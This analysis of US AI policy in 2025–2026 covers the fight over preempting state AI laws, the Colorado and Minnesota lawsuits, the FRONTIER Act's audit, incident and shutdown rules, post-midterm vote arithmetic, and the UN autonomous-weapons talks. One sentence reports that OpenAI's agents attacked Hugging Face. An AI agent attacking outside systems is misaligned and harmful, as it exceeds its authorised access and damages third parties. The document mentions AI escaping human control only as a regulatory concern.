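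The defense bill was a harder route than the budget bill. It was exempt from the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore Democratic support. Neither chamber had included preemption in its version, so negotiators would have had to add it at the end, without an agreed text for members to examine. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the plan. Republicans including Hawley, Greene and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected.

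Scalise said on 2 December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Their reasons are not fully on record, but a dispute over AI could have delayed military pay and weapons programmes, and nothing suggests that the leaders had the votes to win it.

### What Trump ordered

A draft executive order had leaked on 19 November, while preemption was still under discussion for the defense bill. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites "50 different regulatory regimes" as a problem and makes a "minimally burdensome" national framework the administration's policy. It assigned work to several agencies, which finished much of it late or not at all.

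| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by late April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on that list | 11 March 2026 | Guidance on most of the money still missing on 30 September |
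| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its ban on deception overrides state law | 11 March 2026 | Draft statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Could not fall due without the list |
| White House advisers: recommend a law on preemption | None | Recommendation in March |

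The order exempts child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchases of AI, but only from the law that advisers were to recommend to Congress. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list. The White House separately said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but nobody could enforce that promise in court.

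A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, which only tells federal officials what to do. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies adopt with powers Congress has given them. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes the steps from the order to a change in state law: Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The referral is in fact optional, because the order lets the task force choose its own targets, but a court must still grant the injunction.

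The FTC's draft policy statement shows how an agency might try to fill the gap. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the commission warned companies that they might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's. If a state law required deception, a company could not obey both that law and the federal ban on deception. But a court would first have to agree that the state law requires this, and a policy statement does not bind courts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objects on principle, arguing in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

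The FTC's theory would do little against laws like SB 53, which require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents but not to change what a model tells its users. The order relies mainly on the FCC and the courts to override those laws. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI models. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's view of its own powers when a statute is unclear.

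### Broadband money

The financial threat in Trump's order concerned "non-deployment" funds, the roughly $21 billion, or half the BEAD programme, left over after states had planned their new networks. But Congress created the programme in 2021 without any condition on AI laws, and the Supreme Court has long required conditions on federal grants to be clear when states accept them. The order requires Commerce to act only as far as federal law allows.

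Commerce did not get to test that limit in 2026. In March, its telecommunications agency postponed guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). The agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that the guidance would come that summer. On 3 September, the administration released some of the money for another round of network construction. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that in late September senators of both parties, including Collins and the Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, were still asking for the rest of the guidance.

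The delay undermined the threat. Such a condition puts pressure on a state if its neighbours get money that it does not, but every state was waiting for money, whether or not it had passed AI laws. A legislature that dropped an AI bill in the spring would have received nothing for doing so. The delay also annoyed rural Republicans, who had objected when Cruz tied broadband grants to the moratorium.

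California, which has more AI laws than most states, accepted its BEAD funding in November 2026. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state's remaining dispute with the administration was about net neutrality and the duties of telephone companies.

### Colorado's law in court

The administration could try to block state AI laws through the courts, without Congress. Unlike presidents and senates, courts are veto players that act only when someone with a legal stake brings a case, and they must give legal reasons. They can block all or part of a law but cannot write a replacement.

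The first case concerned a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, the only state law that Trump's order criticised by name. On 9 April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block it, partly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with its own complaint, the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling companies to discriminate by race and sex, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

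No judge has ruled on that argument. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might soon change the law. A magistrate judge granted the request on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies would be safe from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

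The pause changed what would happen if the state legislature failed to agree on a new law. Until then, the 2024 law would have taken effect on 30 June, so supporters of strict rules could hold out. After 27 April, holding out would have left them with a law that nobody could enforce for the time being. On 14 May, Polis signed a narrower replacement that requires companies to tell people when automated tools influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

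Lawyers disagree about how far federal pressure caused Colorado's retreat. The National Law Review attributes the replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration, while the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* calls it the result of several years of negotiation. The earlier history supports Taft's account. Polis expressed doubts when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators towards a bill that many already wanted.

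The case continues, because the pause also covers the new law. EPIC notes that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### Minnesota and the limits of litigation

Minnesota resisted for longer. It banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing fits poorly with the White House's promise to leave consumer protection alone.

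To get a preliminary injunction, a company normally has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. In Minnesota, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 September. According to the case tracker AI Challenge Watch (*X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the company would win. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes Frank's observation that the state had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously". xAI appealed the same day.

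In both cases, much depended on the state's attorney general. In Colorado, Weiser agreed not to enforce a law that the governor wanted to replace, so xAI got its pause without having to prove anything. In Minnesota, Keith Ellison defended a popular law, and xAI had to meet the full test.

Neither case concerns rules on training or testing frontier models. If the administration challenged those, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling would make its argument about interstate commerce harder to win. The court upheld a Californian law on pork, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. A free speech argument might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social network X against a Californian law that required platforms to report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 also compels companies to publish information, though a safety plan is less politically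 contentious than a definition of hate speech.

Litigation is also a slow substitute for a federal statute. California, New York and Illinois fall under three federal appeals courts, and a ruling by one does not bind the others. Unless the Supreme Court took a case, the administration would have to win in each court to remove the three states' laws on frontier models. The House's version of the moratorium would have suspended enforcement in every state at once, though the Senate's would have let a state keep its laws if it gave up the money.

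### Did the threat slow the states?

Trump's order does not appear to have deterred the states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois legislators passed their audit bill almost unanimously. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

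The content of the bills changed more than their number. The Associated Press describes a shift from broad laws, such as those against bias in AI systems, to narrower ones. In 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed rules on chatbots, often to protect children, the one subject the White House had repeatedly promised to exempt. Legislators may have chosen it partly for that reason. But lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users had also made it urgent, and governors, including Newsom and Youngkin, had vetoed broad bills well before December 2025.

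Utah provides more direct evidence of pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House sent the state's legislators a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the session ended without its passage. The bill might have failed anyway, as most bills do. Still, the White House could put pressure on Republican legislators without a lawsuit or a grant condition, because they may want the president's endorsement at the next election. In Illinois, the same letter would probably have made Democratic legislators more likely to support the bill.

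## Proposals for federal testing and reporting duties in Congress, 2026–2027

The moratorium that Congress rejected in 2025 would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. The main bills of 2026 combined preemption with duties on frontier developers. None reached a floor vote in either chamber before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, so from January 2027 they will choose which bills advance, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

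### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with two more members from each party.

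The 269-page draft centred on duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same cut-off as in California's SB 53. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these companies would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

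In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models, but not their use, for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to turn Trahan against it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

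On 21 July, Trahan and Obernolte announced a 74-page replacement, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced two days later. It narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier version, now backed the bill, according to a release from Trahan's office. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI was less supportive, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

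The sponsors also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, finds this odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use the channel but would get no new federal protection against being fired for it.

### Who would have to do what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers above it in the table.

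| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
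| **Very large** | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on training but had no product to sell would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

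The auditor would check whether a company has followed its own framework, much as under the Illinois law. The licensed organisation, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would also check whether the framework is adequate, and could reject one that the company had followed fully. A model would pass only if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with risks that would disqualify a less useful one. The bill leaves each verification organisation to propose its own tests and methods when it applies for a licence.

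The incident rules are stricter than California's because they cover loss of control and theft of a model's parameters even when nobody is hurt. Under them, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning of it.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. The Commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only a new act of Congress could bring those models under the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction.

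### Ordering a correction or stopping a model

The licensed organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the organisation would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for failing to reply, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary could make some corrections compulsory by regulation.

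If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also let the secretary act without such an alert, and the secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their approval. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

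A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide, so the decision would come by day 40 at the latest. A final order could then replace the provisional one for 90 days and be renewed. Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order.

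In return, the bill would protect developers by making the emergency order the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. To do this on grounds of imminent catastrophe, an administration would have to follow the bill's timetable and give written reasons. It could still cite a different ground, such as ordinary trade policy, and leave a court to decide whether that was the real one.

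### How an administration could delay the law

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation starting one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to do the work. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due on 28 December, and if the first licence followed in April 2028, the duty would start in April 2029. An administration that opposed the duty could delay it further by finding grounds to reject every applicant. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council rejected a similar arrangement that would have let the Commission decide when the high-risk duties began.

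The bill would make it harder for an administration to neglect enforcement. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports from developers and sue those that broke the law. The US attorney general could block a state's suit by suing the same company first over the same violation. The state could then proceed only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the matter, but states could still sue if the federal government ignored a violation.

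### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the state laws the bill would override, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no date for returning these powers to the states.

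The preemption would apparently take effect immediately, because the bill gives it no later start date. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and during that year California might be unable to enforce its own requirement to publish one. A state could argue that its existing duties are not "new", but the sponsors' list suggests that the sponsors intended to displace those duties.

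States would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and privacy, as well as general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could therefore continue. As written, the bill would also let states require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a requirement does not involve disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. Companies that want a single set of national rules would probably ask Congress to preempt such requirements too.

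### The Senate draft and its rivals

In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill. They had not published a text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them.

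Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

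| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer ones | Developers of the most capable models |
| **Who tests or checks** | Developers, with outside audits | Developers and auditors; licensed organisations for the largest companies | Disputed |
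| **Who can order a correction** | A court, if the developer breaks the rules | The Under Secretary by regulation, or a court if the developer breaks the rules | Not settled |
| **Who can stop a model** | A court, if the developer breaks the rules | The Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| **State law** | No rules on developing models for three years | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overridden, to an extent not yet public |

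Other senators proposed different measures. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed that the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme, which developers would have to join before releasing an advanced system. In September 2026, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned a bill to require a shutdown mechanism, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Vermont independent Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence. These bills showed that alarm about AI crossed party lines, but did little to settle what Congress should do about it.

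### Why no bill reached the floor

A bill in Congress can fail without anyone voting against it, because in each chamber a committee normally has to approve it and the majority's leaders then decide whether to give it time for a vote. The FRONTIER Act never got past the committee stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the Science Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced that Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer had led members of both parties on 16 September in asking House leaders to act immediately.

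House members can force a vote without their leaders' help if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. Republicans who signed would have had to defy their own leaders a few weeks before an election, over a bill the president had not endorsed.

In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He was a negotiator of the Senate draft and, as committee chair, also controlled its next step. He could therefore hold the bill back without explaining whether he disliked the terms or was still bargaining over them. Majority Leader Thune's part in the talks suggests that he was not the main obstacle, although he could have bypassed the committee if he had wanted a quick vote.

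Preemption divided the potential supporters of any bill. The original draft's three-year ban on state rules attracted Obernolte's side but angered the safety groups whose support Trahan needed. The narrower version won over some of those groups but offered less to Republicans who wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. Revising the draft took seven weeks, which left 103 days before the election, mostly taken up by the August recess and the campaign.

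The president gave Republican leaders no reason to hurry. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. Trump had just signed an order for voluntary testing, and in late September he added the voluntary accord with six companies. A Republican who backed compulsory duties would have implied that the president's arrangements were inadequate.

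It is unclear which obstacle mattered most. When the Associated Press canvassed Congress on 15 September, Senator Rick Scott of Florida pointed to unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Congressional leaders often find time for a bill despite a crowded agenda, however, when they and the president want it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress acts only after a "holy heck moment", which suggests that it was still waiting for a crisis.

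Industry opposition does not by itself explain the delay. On 12 September, Amodei said that AI companies must slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him the same day. Rahm Emanuel, formerly Barack Obama's chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this. Publicly asking for a slowdown is different from lobbying for a particular bill, and the companies might still have fought over the details, but their executives could not schedule or block a vote.

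### The vote count after the midterms

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start again in committee.

Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the new Senate, counting the independents who sit with them, according to a letter of 19 November from the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026). They had won in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they had not won a Senate race in decades. With 56 seats, they need these Republican votes:

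| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 of 100 | None |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 290 minus the number of Democrats |

The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. With 55 senators, the Democrats would need five Republicans to end debate and 12 to override a veto. In the House, a bare majority of 218 Democrats would need 72 Republicans for an override, and a majority of 235 would need 55.

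The pivotal senator for a stricter law is still a Republican. If all the Democrats want stricter rules than the Republicans do, the 41st senator, counting from the one who wants the laxest rules, has to agree, as explained earlier. In the old Senate, 12 of the 53 Republicans wanted stricter rules than that senator. In the new one, only three of 44 will, so the Democrats can bargain with the Republicans whose views are closest to theirs. Hawley and Kennedy are obvious candidates, since both have proposed safety measures.

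The change matters much less if Trump intends to veto the bill. The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so supporters would need dozens of Republicans in the House and the 34th senator from the lax end, who would be well inside the Republican party. A president rarely loses that many members of his own party on a bill he opposes. Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but they could not change the override requirement that way.

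Preemption is the most obvious thing supporters could offer Trump, who has asked for a single federal standard since 2025. Suppose preemption secures his signature but loses the bill *k* Democratic senators. Supporters then need 4 + *k* Republicans to end debate, compared with the 11 they would need to override a veto of the bill without preemption. If fewer than seven Democrats leave, the bill with preemption needs fewer Republican votes, and preemption may attract some of those votes on its own. If 15 Democrats leave, supporters need 19 Republicans, which may still be easier than an override if the president is asking Republicans to vote for the bill.

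This calculation assumes that Trump would accept federal duties in exchange. His record is mixed, because he has kept testing voluntary but his administration has also taken models off the market. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly give the Commerce secretary the power to remove models, but would limit the president's freedom to improvise.

A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, with no federal duties attached, has become even less likely. If all 44 Republicans supported it, they would still need 16 Democrats to end debate, compared with seven before. Democratic leaders would also have to schedule the vote. Opponents of new federal rules are better placed, because they need only 41 senators or the president to preserve the status quo.

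### New chairs and a contested leader

Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee in January. By custom, the chair would go to its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, who helped lead the effort to delete the 2025 moratorium. A Democrat will also chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan will be in the majority, and her bill will no longer depend on a Republican chair, though she will still want Obernolte to bring Republican votes.

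Democratic senators first have to choose their leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, who has led them since 2017. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes a tally that had 16 senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen on 23 November. Three more opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 had not taken a clear position. If all 56 vote, the winner needs 29.

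Van Hollen made AI part of his campaign, telling reporters that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. He proposed compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better versions of themselves) where it could let the systems escape human control. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

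Both candidates therefore promise quick action. The leader can decide which bill reaches the floor and how much time it gets, but cannot reduce the number of Republican votes it needs. A leader who has promised strict rules to win the post might also find it harder to accept the compromises that four Republicans, or Trump, would demand.

The contest now involves a dispute over committees. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, asking them to consider a Senate select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of the two chambers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who supports Van Hollen, also wants a joint committee, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946. Schumer's reply relied on the existing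 committees. The day after Hickenlooper's letter, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act quickly.

The effect of a new committee would depend mainly on whether it could send bills to the floor. The atomic energy committee had that power, which was unusual for a joint committee, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. An AI committee with the same power could replace several veto points with one, but the chairs of Commerce and other committees would lose some authority and could oppose the plan. A committee that could only hold hearings would not threaten the chairs' authority and might produce better-informed bills, but those bills would still have to pass through the existing committees. Setting up any new committee would also take time that its supporters say they do not have.

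In the House, George Whitesides of California, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a caucus on AI safety and innovation. A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot approve or block a bill. It could help sponsors find Republican votes, which they would need in large numbers to override a veto.

### Campaign money

Some advocates try to elect different lawmakers instead of persuading the current ones. In the United States, they can use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

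The largest political group on the industry's side, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework over state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic, which had disagreed with Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI about SB 1047, gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

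The campaign against Bores could not have removed him from the state legislature before Governor Hochul decided on his bill, because he was running for a seat in Congress. She signed it about a month after the campaign began, but only after winning major concessions. A more plausible aim was to warn other legislators that sponsoring such a bill could draw a similar campaign against them. Success of that kind would be nearly impossible to measure, because election results do not show when a legislator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid attack advertisements.

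Wins and losses are poor evidence of what super PAC spending achieved. Super PACs often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so their record overstates their influence. Their advertisements may be about prices or immigration and never mention AI, so a victory does not necessarily mean that voters agreed with the donors. Other groups also spend in the same races. Estimating the effect would require comparing similar contests with and without the spending, and only a few contests have been fought over AI.

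A victory also matters less for the vote count if both leading candidates belong to the same party. If a super PAC helps one Democrat beat another in a safe district, the number of Republicans needed to override a veto stays the same, though the winner may still change a committee's work or the party's position. The Democratic gains in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas did move the Senate's pivotal vote, but they came in a national swing against the president's party, so they are hard to credit to either side's spending on AI.

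The election as a whole is equally ambiguous. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, describes it as rarely the headline issue. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which may reflect fear of regulation, but investors had other reasons to sell. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, but senators cannot tell from that figure whether voters prefer the FRONTIER Act to a state law.

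Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will act against its donors, and wrote that it would never "bite the hand that feeds it". But the donors want different things, and a member who offends one side may now attract money from the other. The four Republican senators whose votes the Democrats need may be harder to influence with threats or promises, because senators serve six years and only about a third will face voters in 2028.

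## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

In the United Nations forum on autonomous weapons, a single state can block any proposal, whereas a bill in the US Senate can pass with 40 senators opposed. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and armies have begun to use them, for example in Ukraine. Diplomats have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone.

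The convention has five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties negotiate a protocol together, then each decides whether to join it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or the United States unless they ratified it. But by objecting, they prevent other countries from adopting one in this forum.

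The 128 parties decide everything by consensus, from protocol texts to meeting agendas. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for leaving the forum, quotes a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but any party can veto it by objecting.

The parties have occasionally agreed to a ban by consensus. In 1995 they outlawed blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites this precedent in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). No major power depended on such lasers, so they gave up little by agreeing. Supporters of strict rules have also used the veto. In 2011 the United States and other large producers wanted a CCW protocol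 that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states blocked it because it would have undercut the complete ban they had agreed elsewhere.

### The expert group since 2017

The parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but they do not require any state to give up a weapon.

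Most governments came to favour a treaty that would ban systems that cannot operate lawfully or under meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. At a review conference in December 2021, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch. The group received a mandate only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the group's agenda, citing sanctions that kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the remaining sessions were informal. That July, Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from commenting on the draft report.

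The group's next mandate was more specific: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, as quoted in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a strategy paper from the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots. The chair gathered these elements in a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. The ICRC judged the August 2026 draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW. But the group also needed consensus for its final report, and the United States and Russia had the text heavily weakened before they accepted it, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

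### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's mandate ended with the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In October, 50 states had asked the conference to authorise 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they were more than three quarters of its members.

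In the first dispute, Russia objected to the European Union, an observer, using its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and wanted any party to be able to cut them off. Two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting an agenda. When the conference opened, Russia blocked that agenda too on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

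Once the delegates reached the mandate itself, its supporters gave way step by step. The table follows Løvold's account of the wording.

| Time | The expert group's proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
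| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

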